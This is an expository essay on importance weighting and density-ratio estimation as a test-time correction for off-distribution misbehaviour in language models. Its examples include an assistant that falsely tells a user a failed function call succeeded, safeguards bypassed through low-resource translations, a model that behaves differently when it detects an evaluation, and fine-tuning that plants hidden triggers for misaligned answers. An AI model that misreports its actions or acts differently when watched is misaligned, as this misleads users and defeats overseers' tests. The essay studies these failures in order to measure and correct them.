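# Importance reweighting as a test-time correction for off-distribution misbehaviour

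## What importance weights are and where they can act

Importance weighting is a statistical method for learning about one population from data from another. It weights each item by the ratio of its probability in the population of interest to its probability in the population that supplied the data. Survey statisticians use it when a sample has too few young people, and machine-learning engineers use it when the data used to build a system differ from the data the system receives in use.

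This mismatch is common with language models, because developers train and test a model on one mix of prompts and users then send another. "Off-distribution misbehaviour" here means that a model behaves well on prompts like those in its training data but badly on prompts unlike them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its benchmark for monitoring systems. An assistant calls a function in outside software to add "buy groceries" to a user's to-do list. The call returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the item is now on the list. A guard model (a classifier that labels inputs or responses as safe or unsafe) labels the exchange safe. In the guard model's training data, every function call succeeded and was labelled "safe", so it had no example from which to learn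 that a reply after a failed call can be a lie.

A reward model scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement. An inference-time patch is a safety measure that operators add around or during generation without changing the model's parameters. Engineers often call those parameters "weights" too, but here "weight" always means an importance weight. Whether importance weighting can serve as such a patch depends on what is being weighted.

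### The identity and its conditions

Write p for the source distribution, which supplied the data, and q for the target distribution, which matters in use. The density ratio of an item x is q(x)/p(x). A ratio of 10 means that x is ten times likelier in use than in the data. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on x, for instance the probability that the model fails on that prompt. The average loss in use is then

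E_q[ℓ(x)] = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(x)

= E_p[(q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(x)].

The first line multiplies and divides by p(x), and the second expresses the sum as an average over p. A tester who has only source prompts can therefore multiply each loss by its density ratio, take the mean, and get an unbiased estimate of the average loss under q. Texts are discrete, so a sum is enough; the lecture chapter *Importance sampling* gives both this form and the integral for continuous quantities. The notation can be reversed in the simulation literature. That chapter and Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, use p for the target and q for the distribution that supplies the draws.

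The identity requires two conditions. The first is that p(x) must be positive wherever q(x)ℓ(x) is not zero. Since nobody knows beforehand where the loss is zero, Owen recommends the stricter rule that p(x) be positive wherever q(x) is. Under this rule, the support of the source (the set of items to which it gives non-zero probability) must contain the support of the target. If the data contain no prompts of a particular kind, reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

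The other condition is that ℓ(x) means the same thing in the source and the target. A loss usually compares the system's output with a right answer y, so the right answer for a given x must not differ between the two. This is the covariate shift assumption, under which the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of y given x does not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) includes y in the derivation and uses the assumption in exactly one step, where the source's distribution of y given x replaces the target's. A fixed language model meets half of this condition automatically, because its distribution over responses to a given prompt does not depend on what other prompts are sent. The evaluator must meet the other half by judging a given response by the same standard in both settings.

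The KL divergence is a common single-number summary of how far apart the two distributions are. It is the average log density ratio under the target, E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))], in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite when the target gives probability to items outside the source's support.

The identity was used in simulation long before it was used in machine learning. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied it to fitting a model under covariate shift. If the model family cannot express the true relation between x and y, then with enough data the best weight is the density ratio. If the family can express it, ordinary unweighted fitting is best. With samples of moderate size, the best choice is somewhere in between. Weighting by the ratio is still the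 default. *TILT* (2026) calls it the standard correction while proposing a method that doesn't use the ratio, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that it can be unstable in finite samples.

### Other kinds of shift

Covariate shift is one of several ways training data can differ from deployment data, and the correct weight depends on which kind of shift occurs.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Weight |
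|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs occur | The right answer for each input | q(x)/p(x) |
| Target shift (label shift, prior probability shift) | How often each label occurs | What inputs with a given label look like | q(y)/p(y) |
| Sample selection bias | Which items enter the data | The population behind the data | P(selected) / P(selected given x) |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | Perhaps the mix of inputs | No weight on inputs repairs it |

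Under target shift, the ratio depends only on the output (*Learning under Target Shift*, 2026). Suppose one prompt in 1,000 was harmful when engineers collected data for a guard model, one in 20 is harmful now, and harmful prompts look the same as before. Every harmful example then gets a weight of 50, regardless of its wording, and every harmless one gets a weight of about 0.95.

Selection bias is easy to overlook in safety work because developers see only a selected sample of failures. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that AI incident databases draw mostly on English-language news and so over-represent harms in the English-speaking world. The weight in the table corrects this kind of bias only if selection depends on the input alone. If people are also more likely to report some outcomes than others for the same input, the formula no longer holds.

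Input weights can't correct for concept shift, where the right answer to the same input changes. After an election brings in a new prime minister, the old answer to "Who is the prime minister?" is wrong no matter how much weight the example gets.

### English and Swahili

Suppose a model fails on 1% of English prompts and 20% of Swahili prompts. Its developers test it on 2,000 prompts, of which 95% are English and 5% are Swahili. In deployment, half the prompts are English and half are Swahili.

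| | English | Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Failures | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Share of test set, p | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Share of deployment, q | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Weight, q/p | 0.526 | 10 | |
| Weighted failures | 10 | 200 | 210 |

The plain average is 39 failures in 2,000, or 1.95%. The weighted average is 210 in 2,000, or 10.5%, which will be the failure rate in deployment (half of 1% plus half of 20%). The KL divergence between the two mixes is 0.83 nats, a modest gap for text. Survey statisticians call this calculation post-stratification, and language-model evaluators use it as well. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) sorts prompts into strata by difficulty and weights each stratum by its share of the original dataset, because rewriting the prompts in new styles had lost some of them.

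The failure rates in the example are invented, but real models have shown a gap in the same direction. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that when Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data in 2023, the rate at which prompts got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. More recently, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 75 harmful requests in six languages. The English versions drew no unsafe responses and the Swahili versions drew eight, or 10.7%. With the same weights as in the example, these rates give an estimated failure rate of 0.53% on the 95-to-5 mix and 5.3% on the even one. The 5.3% estimate depends entirely on eight responses that a small classifier labelled as unsafe, and eight in 75 is compatible with a true Swahili rate of about 5% to about 20%.

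Weighting by language also assumes that the Swahili prompts in the test resemble those in deployment. Gaikwad used machine translations of English requests, and translation strips out slang, code-mixing and local euphemism, so he treats his numbers as a lower bound. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) analyse the general problem in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. Some differences between source and target, such as who wrote the text, never appear in the text itself. Others appear in the text but not in the numerical representation from which an engineer computes the ratio. Either way, the covariate-shift assumption fails for the available variables, and the weighted estimate is biased. Lin and colleagues bound the bias by a product of several terms, including how much the missing variables would add to a prediction of the loss and how much they would add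 to the ratio. If either of those is zero, the bias is zero. Neither is likely to be zero in the Swahili case, because slang is more common in deployment than in translated prompts and plausibly changes how often the model fails.

### What a weight on an input leaves alone

The weights in the example raised the estimate from 1.95% to 10.5% but did not change any of the model's answers. Apart from randomness in sampling its responses, the model fails on the same 20 of the 100 Swahili test prompts with or without the weights.

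A fixed model's response to an input does not depend on how common that input is. Amos Storkey illustrates this with smoking in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A doctor predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer from their recent smoking habits. If a public smoking ban then changes how common those habits are, the prediction for a patient with given habits should stay the same, because other people's habits don't affect that patient's risk. Similarly, a model's response to a Swahili prompt does not depend on how many other prompts are in Swahili.

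Applying importance weights to rewards at test time does not help either. Suppose a system draws several candidate responses y to a prompt x and returns the one with the highest reward r(x, y). If the prompt's weight is 10, every candidate's reward is multiplied by 10, so their order is unchanged and the system returns the same response.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reweights a model's results on an old coding benchmark to predict its score on a new one. This relies on the fact that once the model and the scoring rule are fixed, the distribution of prompts alone determines the expected score. Across four CodeLlama models, the predictions missed by an average of about 1.1 points out of 100 on a measure of similarity to reference code. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the two benchmarks were already close and left the weights little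 to correct. Linear regression, one of the baselines, missed by about 1.7 points. Its errors were equal and opposite when each benchmark was predicted from the other, which is the pattern that results from simply using one benchmark's average as the prediction for the other. Still, the experiment uses input weights for what they can do, which is to predict how an unchanged model will score.

Reweighting can change an estimate without changing the decision based on it. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for 15 language models. This changed the models' scores but not their ranking. A buyer who wanted the highest-scoring model would have made the same choice, but a buyer who needed a score above some fixed level might have chosen differently.

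For a ratio over inputs to change behaviour, then, somebody has to feed it into something that can change:

- **Retraining.** Developers can weight the Swahili examples by 10 and fit the model again. How much this achieves depends on how flexible the model is. Storkey describes fitting a straight line to curved data, where weighting pulls the line towards the region that matters and away from the rest. A model that can already follow the whole curve has less to gain, which is Shimodaira's second half again.
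- **A threshold.** An operator can weight the data used to decide how suspicious a prompt must look before the guard model blocks it. Prompts near the old threshold may then get different treatment, though the language model behind the guard is as it was.
- **An estimate on which somebody acts.** A team that would ship at 1.95% may hold back at 10.5%, or may choose abstention for Swahili, passing those prompts to a person or a fallback system.

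### Weights on responses

A ratio over responses, by contrast, varies among the candidates for a single prompt. In the failed function call example, suppose the model responds to the error by falsely reporting success with probability 0.7 and honestly reporting the error with probability 0.3. The operator would prefer probabilities of 0.1 for the false report and 0.9 for the honest one. The density ratios are then 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, for the false report and 0.9/0.3, or 3, for the honest one.

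Suppose the system now draws 1,000 responses and returns one at random, with a chance proportional to its ratio. About 700 draws are false reports, with a total weight of 100, and about 300 are honest, with a total weight of 900. The user therefore gets an honest report nine times in ten instead of three, so importance weighting has corrected the system's output at inference time without changing the model's parameters. The arithmetic is the same as in the Swahili example, but here the ratio applies to responses, which the system can choose between.

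The condition on support also applies here. If the model never produces the honest report, reweighting can't recover it, however many responses the system draws. The preferred distribution also matters. In practice it usually comes from a reward model, and one whose training data includes no failed calls may score the cheerful false report above the honest one. If the preferred probabilities are 0.9 for the false report and 0.1 for the honest one, the same procedure raises the rate of false reports from 70% to 90%.

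## Whether the training data cover the new inputs

In the Swahili example, 100 test prompts supplied half the total weight. Without them, no choice of weights would have revealed the failures, so checking coverage comes before estimating a density ratio.

### What the weighted average leaves out

Let U be the set of inputs that occur in deployment but never under the source, so that q(x) > 0 and p(x) = 0. The support condition is that U is empty. If it isn't, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is undefined on U, but nothing in the calculation breaks, because an engineer only computes ratios for inputs that are in the data. The weighted average simply converges to the wrong number:

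E_p[(q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(x)] = Σ_{p(x)>0} q(x) ℓ(x) = E_q[ℓ(x)] − Σ_{x in U} q(x) ℓ(x).

When the target has inputs outside the source's support, the weighted average omits their entire contribution to the true average. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted average is then always too low if the loss is strictly positive. A failure rate can be zero on the unseen inputs, so its weighted average is either correct or too low, which would make the system look more reliable than it is.

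Many engineers rescale their weights to average exactly 1, which hides missing coverage. With exact ratios, the average weight over the source equals the share of deployment inputs that the source covers, so if U holds 2% of deployment inputs, the average weight is about 0.98. After rescaling, the result is the failure rate on covered inputs alone. Reporting it as the overall rate assumes that inputs in U fail equally often.

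The reverse mismatch, where the source covers more than the target, is much less serious. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, give the example of a tester who wants to measure a classifier's accuracy on handwritten English letters but has only German documents. Letters that English lacks get a weight of zero. They add noise to the estimate but no bias.

Numerical stability doesn't show that the training data cover the new inputs either. *TILT* stays bounded even when source and target have no inputs in common. With enough data, it minimises the squared error on the target, weighted by p(x)/(p(x) + λq(x)), where λ is a positive tuning constant. This weight never exceeds 1, but it is 0 on U, so errors on unseen inputs don't affect the objective.

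### Two models that no weighting can tell apart

Suppose models A and B respond identically to every input in the source's support and differ only on U. Then for any weights w,

Σ w(x_i) ℓ_A(x_i) = Σ w(x_i) ℓ_B(x_i),

because the two sums are equal term by term. Their true failure rates can still differ by as much as q(U), the share of deployment inputs in U. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it are compatible with exactly the same data, however much of it there is.

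Fang and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a two-by-two grid. A classifier must label points as red or blue, and its training data come only from the two squares on the left, one of each colour. In one version, the squares on the right have the same colours as those beside them, and in the other the colours are reversed. The density ratio is 1/2 everywhere on the left in both versions, so weighting changes nothing. A classifier that extends its boundary straight across labels every point correctly in the first version but only half of them in the second.

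New labels fixed the problem in the second version. Fang and colleagues propose a method that splits a small labelled sample from the target into covered and uncovered parts. It uses the covered part to weight the training data and trains directly on the uncovered part. One labelled point in each unseen square was enough to recover the reversed pattern.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the corresponding argument for language models. Any test observes a finite set of interactions, and two hypotheses about a model can make the same predictions for all of them but different predictions elsewhere. The paper is mostly about models whose behaviour depends on signs that they are being tested. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied perfectly when a prompt explicitly marked an evaluation and diverged when the prompt only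 implied one.

The hidden condition can be unrelated to testing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question ended with "in the maritime industry". In a second experiment, the fine-tuning data were 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the plain questions were misaligned, but the rate reached 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string.

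A tester who has only the plain questions can't recover the maritime figure by reweighting, since zero failures times any weight is zero. The fish recipes in the fine-tuning data don't help this tester, because the support condition applies to the dataset that supplies the losses, which here is the test set. The developer, who knows about the recipes, at least has a reason to write test prompts about fish.

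### Bounds on the failure rate

Although the data can't say how often the model fails on U, they still limit the overall rate. If U makes up a share u of deployment inputs and the model fails on a fraction r of the rest, then

(1 − u) · r ≤ overall failure rate ≤ (1 − u) · r + u.

The lower end assumes that the model never fails on unseen inputs and the upper end that it always does. With r = 0.1%:

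| Share of deployment inputs unseen, u | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0999% | 0.1999% |
| 2% | 0.098% | 2.098% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 10.09% |

The interval is exactly as wide as u. More test data on covered inputs would make the estimate of r more precise but would not narrow the interval. In the 2% case, the upper end is 21 times the 0.1% rate on covered inputs, so the unseen 2% matters far more to a safety claim than any more precise estimate of that rate.

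These are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses them to evaluate a new decision rule with data collected under an old one. It then narrows them by assuming smoothness, meaning that the average outcome can change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If every unseen prompt is within 0.5 units of a covered prompt whose failure rate is 0.1%, and L is 0.1, then the failure rate on unseen prompts is at most 5.1%, and the overall upper bound falls from 2.098% to 0.2%.

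Data from the covered region cannot confirm that L holds outside it. Khan and colleagues suggest varying L to see how much the conclusion depends on it. There is reason to be pessimistic about language models. In the recipe experiment, adding four words raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 4.3%, and a hidden trigger is designed so that a small change in text causes a large change in behaviour.

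Labels narrow the interval without that assumption. If a team collects 300 random prompts of the unseen kind and the model fails on none, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that kind is below about 1%. If r is known precisely, the upper bound becomes 0.098% + 2% × 1%, or about 0.118%.

### Nominal and practical support

The support condition looks easy to meet for responses. A language model's last step is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities greater than zero, so every string has some probability and is nominally in the model's support.

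Now suppose a response has probability 10⁻¹² under the model and 0.1 under the preferred distribution, so its weight is 10¹¹. The chance that it appears in a million draws is about one in a million. In nearly every run of a million draws, the estimate of its probability under the preferred distribution is therefore 0. When it does appear, the estimate is 10¹¹ divided by a million, or 100,000. The average over all runs is the correct value, 0.1, but no single run gives a useful answer, so the response is effectively outside the support.

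The practical support thus depends on the number of draws. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that best-of-N sampling fails when none of the N draws is a good response, which happens with probability (1 − π)^N if good responses have total probability π. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) treats the probability a model gives to good responses as what determines whether such methods can work. By the same arithmetic, a kind of prompt that makes up one in 100,000 source prompts has a 98% chance of being absent from a test set of 2,000.

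Sampling settings can also remove the nominal support for some tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely next tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p. All other tokens get a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and top-p sampling at 0.95 drops the third. The sampler then draws the first two with probabilities 0.60/0.95 and 0.35/0.95. The importance weight for converting these draws back to the full model is 0.95 for both, so reweighting scales them equally and does not restore the third token.

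In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with two billion parameters. They drew its responses with top-k and top-p sampling, which exclude unlikely tokens, while the training rule assumed the full distribution. This mismatch made the randomness of the model's outputs drift. Weighting each token by its importance ratio left 98% of the drift, and they prove that no other weighting of the sampled tokens removes it. Changing the sampling temperature alters tokens' probabilities without excluding any, and exact importance ratios do remove the drift in that case.

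Truncation may not show up in the logs. Wang and colleagues point out that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by default returns probabilities computed before truncation. An engineer who divides the model's probabilities by these gets a ratio of 1 for every token and may conclude that there is no mismatch. The engineer has to get the sampling settings from the configuration instead.

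### When the features leave out what matters

In practice, engineers compute the density ratio from numerical features h(x), such as an embedding, rather than from the full text x. This makes the covariate-shift assumption stricter, because the average loss among inputs with the same h(x) must be the same in source and target. This may not hold, because two prompts can have almost the same features but call for opposite behaviour.

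Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found such pairs. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was the right advice, such as advice to researchers on reproducibility. They then asked about cases where the same advice would violate someone's privacy, such as when the data came from a mobile app's users. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model. In the original models' internal representations, the privacy questions were nearly as similar to the training questions as those were to one another. A ratio based on these representations would treat the privacy questions as well covered by the training data.

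Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 good examples from the privacy domain returned the rate to its level before fine-tuning. As with the four squares, the remedy was labelled data from the right part of the input space, and someone had to know which part to sample.

The bias bound of Lin and colleagues puts a number on such omissions. It applies to a standard correction that combines the weights α(h) with a model g(h) that predicts the loss from the features:

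E_p[α(h) · (ℓ − g(h))] + E_q[g(h)].

This is accurate if either α or g is, provided that the features capture every relevant difference. If they don't, the bias satisfies

|bias| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Two of the terms can be computed from the data. σ² is the average squared error of g on the source, and ν² is the average squared weight. The other three describe the omitted variables. C_Y is their effect on the predicted loss, C_D is their effect on the weights, and ρ is how strongly the two effects are correlated.

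In the English and Swahili example, with language as the only feature, σ is about 0.13 and ν about 2.3, so their product is about 0.30. If the product of the three unknown terms is 0.1, the 10.5% estimate could be off by 3 percentage points in either direction.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the bias matters in practice by using GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training, to predict its performance on two rewritten versions. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic of the solution. The standard correction overestimated performance on both, and by more when the logic had changed. They then used the true results to work out how strong the omitted variables must be to explain these errors, and the changed logic required much stronger ones.

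The measured overlap depended heavily on the choice of features. With GPT-4.1's own representations, the weights showed a substantial difference between MATH and the version with changed logic. With most of the simpler features, which came from word lists and older language models, ν² was close to 1. The weights were therefore nearly equal, and the two sets of problems appeared to overlap almost perfectly even though they need different reasoning. High measured overlap may only mean that the features are too crude to capture the change.

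The unknown terms are also hard to guess. Lin and colleagues trained models to do well under the worst bias the bound allows, for a range of assumed values of ρ · C_Y · C_D. Performance on the target peaked at an assumed value of about 0.8 for a dataset of emotional language and about 0.06 for one of hate speech. Those values would allow errors of 24 points and 1.8 points in the Swahili example. Without some labels from the target, an engineer has little basis for choosing between them.

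### Three checks on coverage

The simplest check is to sort source and deployment inputs into categories and compare the counts. Useful categories include language, topic, the format specified in the system prompt, and whether a function call succeeded. Counting failed calls would have exposed the gap in the guard model's training data, which contained none. Combinations matter too. Twenty languages, ten topics and five formats make 1,000 combinations, so a test set of 2,000 prompts can cover every language, topic and format and still leave many combinations empty. The check misses any distinction that has no category, such as whether an input concerns seafood, which few testers would have thought to include.

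A second check is to take a random sample of deployment inputs, retrieve the few nearest source inputs for each, and have a person judge whether the same behaviour would be right for both. This can catch the privacy failures, which a distance score alone would miss. However, a person can read only a limited number of inputs, so rare kinds are easily missed. In a sample of 300, a kind that makes up one in 1,000 inputs has a 74% chance of not appearing.

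The third check turns distance into a number that can go into the bounds:

1. Hold out some source inputs and measure the distance from each to its nearest neighbour among the rest.
2. Set the threshold at the distance that 99% of them fall within.
3. Count the share of deployment inputs whose nearest source input is further away than that.

The threshold is set so that about 1% of familiar inputs exceed it. If 3% of deployment inputs do, roughly 2% are probably of an unseen kind. When in doubt, a stricter threshold is safer, because Fang and colleagues found that mistaking uncovered examples for covered ones hurt their method more than the opposite error. A general statistical test for whether two samples differ can't replace this count, because it comes out positive both when new kinds of input have appeared and when old ones have only changed in frequency. Estimates of the ratio can't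 replace it either, because they can be very inaccurate when the samples barely overlap, as Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) show in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*.

Distance from the training data fails to identify unfamiliar inputs when they have familiar features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use this distance to detect pictures of dogs. The score was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features didn't separate them. In a larger model, the features that best exposed one kind of unfamiliar image made others harder to detect, so there is no single good set of features to switch to.

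The measured share therefore underestimates u whenever the check classifies some unseen inputs as familiar, and an upper bound of 2.098% computed from it can be too low. An operator can apply the same threshold in deployment and send distant inputs to a person or a fallback system, but the inputs that the check misses will still go to the model.

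## Estimating the density ratio

In the Swahili example, the ratios came from counting. Swahili made up 5% of test prompts and 50% of deployment prompts. Counting works when inputs fall into a few large categories. For finer distinctions, an engineer needs a ratio for each text, and how hard it is to get one depends on whether the text is a response or an input.

### Known ratios and learned ratios

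A language model assigns a probability to every response, so the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same response can be computed by subtracting their log-probabilities and exponentiating the difference. If a response's token log-probabilities sum to −180 under the new model and −183 under the old one, the ratio is e³, or about 20. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares a model in training with its fixed reference model in this way. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) treats an upper limit on the ratio between two models as a setting to tune, which removes the need to estimate a ratio.

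Nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will send a given prompt. The engineer has only one sample of source prompts and one of deployment prompts. Most methods estimate the ratio directly from these samples because, as *Learning under Target Shift* warns, fitting a density to each sample and dividing amplifies errors, especially where the source density is near zero. For example, underestimating the source density by 0.001 doubles the ratio where the true density is 0.002, but raises it by only about 1% where the true density is 0.1.

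### A classifier as a ratio estimator

The most common method trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Pool n_p source inputs, labelled 0, with n_q target inputs, labelled 1, and let c(x) be the classifier's probability that x came from the target. By Bayes' rule, the ideal output is

c(x) = n_q · q(x) / (n_q · q(x) + n_p · p(x)).

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator and leaves (n_q/n_p) · q(x)/p(x). Hence

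q(x)/p(x) = (n_p/n_q) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

With 10,000 training examples and 500 deployment examples, the correction factor is 20. An output of 0.5 means the input is 20 times as likely in deployment as in training, and an input equally likely in both gets an output of 1/21, or about 0.048. The factor cancels if the engineer rescales the weights to average 1, but it matters if the engineer first clips them at a fixed limit.

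The classifier should not weight the same examples it was trained on. A flexible classifier can memorise them, which pushes its outputs for source examples towards 0 and makes their weights too small. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids this with cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and computes the weights for each part with a classifier trained on the others.

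The form of the classifier also affects the estimated ratio. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that logistic regression gives the right ratio when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the Gaussian (bell curve) family. Distributions of prompts are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

Even an accurate classifier can give bad density ratios, because c/(1 − c) is very sensitive to small changes in c when c is close to 1. With equal sample sizes, an output of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99 and an output of 0.999 gives 999. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, since both outputs lead to the same classification. But a single failure in a test set of 2,000 prompts adds about 5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate if its weight is 99, and about 50 if its weight is 999. The same absolute error is harmless near 0, where outputs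 of 0.01 and 0.001 both give weights close to zero.

### Kernel mean matching and direct fitting

Kernel mean matching chooses weights for the source examples so that their weighted average features match the target's average features, without training a classifier. If language is the only feature, weights of 0.526 for English and 10 for Swahili match the averages exactly, because they raise Swahili's share from 5% to the target's 50%. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, extends the matching to a very large set of features. The method is attractive mainly because it needs no model of either density.

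Direct ratio fitting instead picks a formula r(x) for the ratio and adjusts its parameters. One version, KLIEP, maximises the average of log r over the target sample while keeping the average of r over the source sample at 1. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) explains that this problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

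Another version minimises the squared error between r and the true ratio. The true ratio is unknown, but it drops out when the square is expanded:

½ E_p[(r(x) − q(x)/p(x))²] = ½ E_p[r(x)²] − E_q[r(x)] + constant.

We can compute both averages on the right from the samples. If r is a weighted sum of fixed functions, the minimum has an exact formula. *Machine Failure Detection Based on Projected Quantum Models* (2026) cites the resulting speed and stability as its reason for choosing this method.

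All these estimates can become very large where the source density is small. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore uses the relative density ratio, q/(αq + (1 − α)p), which never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.1, true ratios of 99 and 999 become 9.2 and 9.9. However, an average with these weights is a biased estimate of the average over the target.

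### When the samples separate perfectly

The classifier method depends on the classifier making some mistakes. Choi and colleagues explain why with two Gaussians of variance 1, the target centred at m and the source at −m. The true log ratio is 2mx, so a logistic regression on x should learn a slope of 2m. But if every target example lies above zero and every source example lies below it, a steeper slope always fits the data better, so no finite slope is the best fit. In practice, the slope then depends on when training stops or how strongly the engineer penalises large parameters. The source examples, the ones that need weights, all get weights near zero.

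More data helps only if some of it falls between the source and the target, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with m². At m = 3, the KL divergence is 18 nats, and about 13 of 10,000 target examples fall on the source's side of zero. At m = 5, the divergence is 50 nats, and the chance that any of 10,000 target examples falls on that side is about 0.3%.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, classifier estimates typically worked well when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats and were often severely inaccurate when it was much larger. They also ran a toy experiment to test whether a shortage of samples is enough to cause the problem. Both densities were Gaussian, with a standard deviation of one millionth for the numerator and 1 for the denominator. The classifier had the correct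 form and a single unknown parameter, which they fitted by grid search, so neither a wrong model nor poor optimisation could explain the error. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth. Multiplying the sample size by a constant factor reduced the error by only a constant amount.

The 20-nat figure is a rule of thumb, and estimation can fail below it. The two distributions in the toy experiment are only about 13.3 nats apart by the standard formula for Gaussians.

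### Bridging the gap

The remedy that Rhodes and colleagues propose is to replace one easy classification task with several harder ones. They construct intermediate datasets m₁, …, m_K between the target and the source and use the identity

q(x)/p(x) = q(x)/m₁(x) · m₁(x)/m₂(x) · … · m_K(x)/p(x).

The intermediate data come from randomly pairing target and source examples and mixing each pair, either by averaging their numerical features in changing proportions or by swapping features a few at a time. A classifier estimates each ratio on the right, and multiplying these estimates gives an estimate of the full ratio. In the toy experiment, this method gave a better estimate with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On 320-dimensional Gaussians, it remained accurate at about 80 nats.

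The remedy has its own distribution shift. Each classifier learns from two neighbouring datasets, but the product requires all of them to be accurate at the same x. The classifier for m₃/m₄, for example, must give a ratio for source examples that may look nothing like its training data. Rhodes and colleagues mentioned this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), which Rhodes and both colleagues co-wrote, showed that it can be harmful. On a simple pair of Gaussians, each classifier was accurate on its own training data, but the classifiers and their product were inaccurate on examples from the two original distributions.

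Their alternative trains one classifier to sort examples into the source, the target and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap both. The log ratio is the difference between the classifier's raw scores for "target" and "source". Because the classifier sees data from all the distributions during training, it has no separate pieces to use out of place. They compared the methods on Gaussians with a known divergence, in nats:

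| Problem | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multi-class classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The multi-class method is by far the best here, but its estimates can still be off by 20 nats or more in high dimensions. Srivastava and colleagues give no bound on its error and say that the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the result.

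Later methods mostly use a continuous path instead of separate steps. As one distribution gradually turns into the other, the log density at x changes, and the total change is the log ratio. A neural network learns the rate of change, and the engineer adds it up along the path. In *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025) cut the time for a training step on images of handwritten digits from 347 milliseconds to 58, with a slightly better fit (1.26 bits per dimension instead of 1.30). They also prove an error bound that shrinks with more samples and finer steps. They caution that densities obtained from estimated ratios may not sum to 1, which can distort scores such as bits per dimension.

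*Any-Step Density Ratio Estimation via Interval-Annealed Secant Alignment* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the network to predict the average rate of change over a whole stretch of the path, so there is little left to add up. On Gaussians 40 nats apart, its estimate of the divergence had a mean squared error of 0.72 with only two uses of the network per example, compared with 1,215.69 and 500.04 for two earlier methods. With ten uses, the earlier methods' errors fell to 7.08 and 59.70, so much of the advantage is speed. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) has a similar aim and approximates the whole sum in one step.

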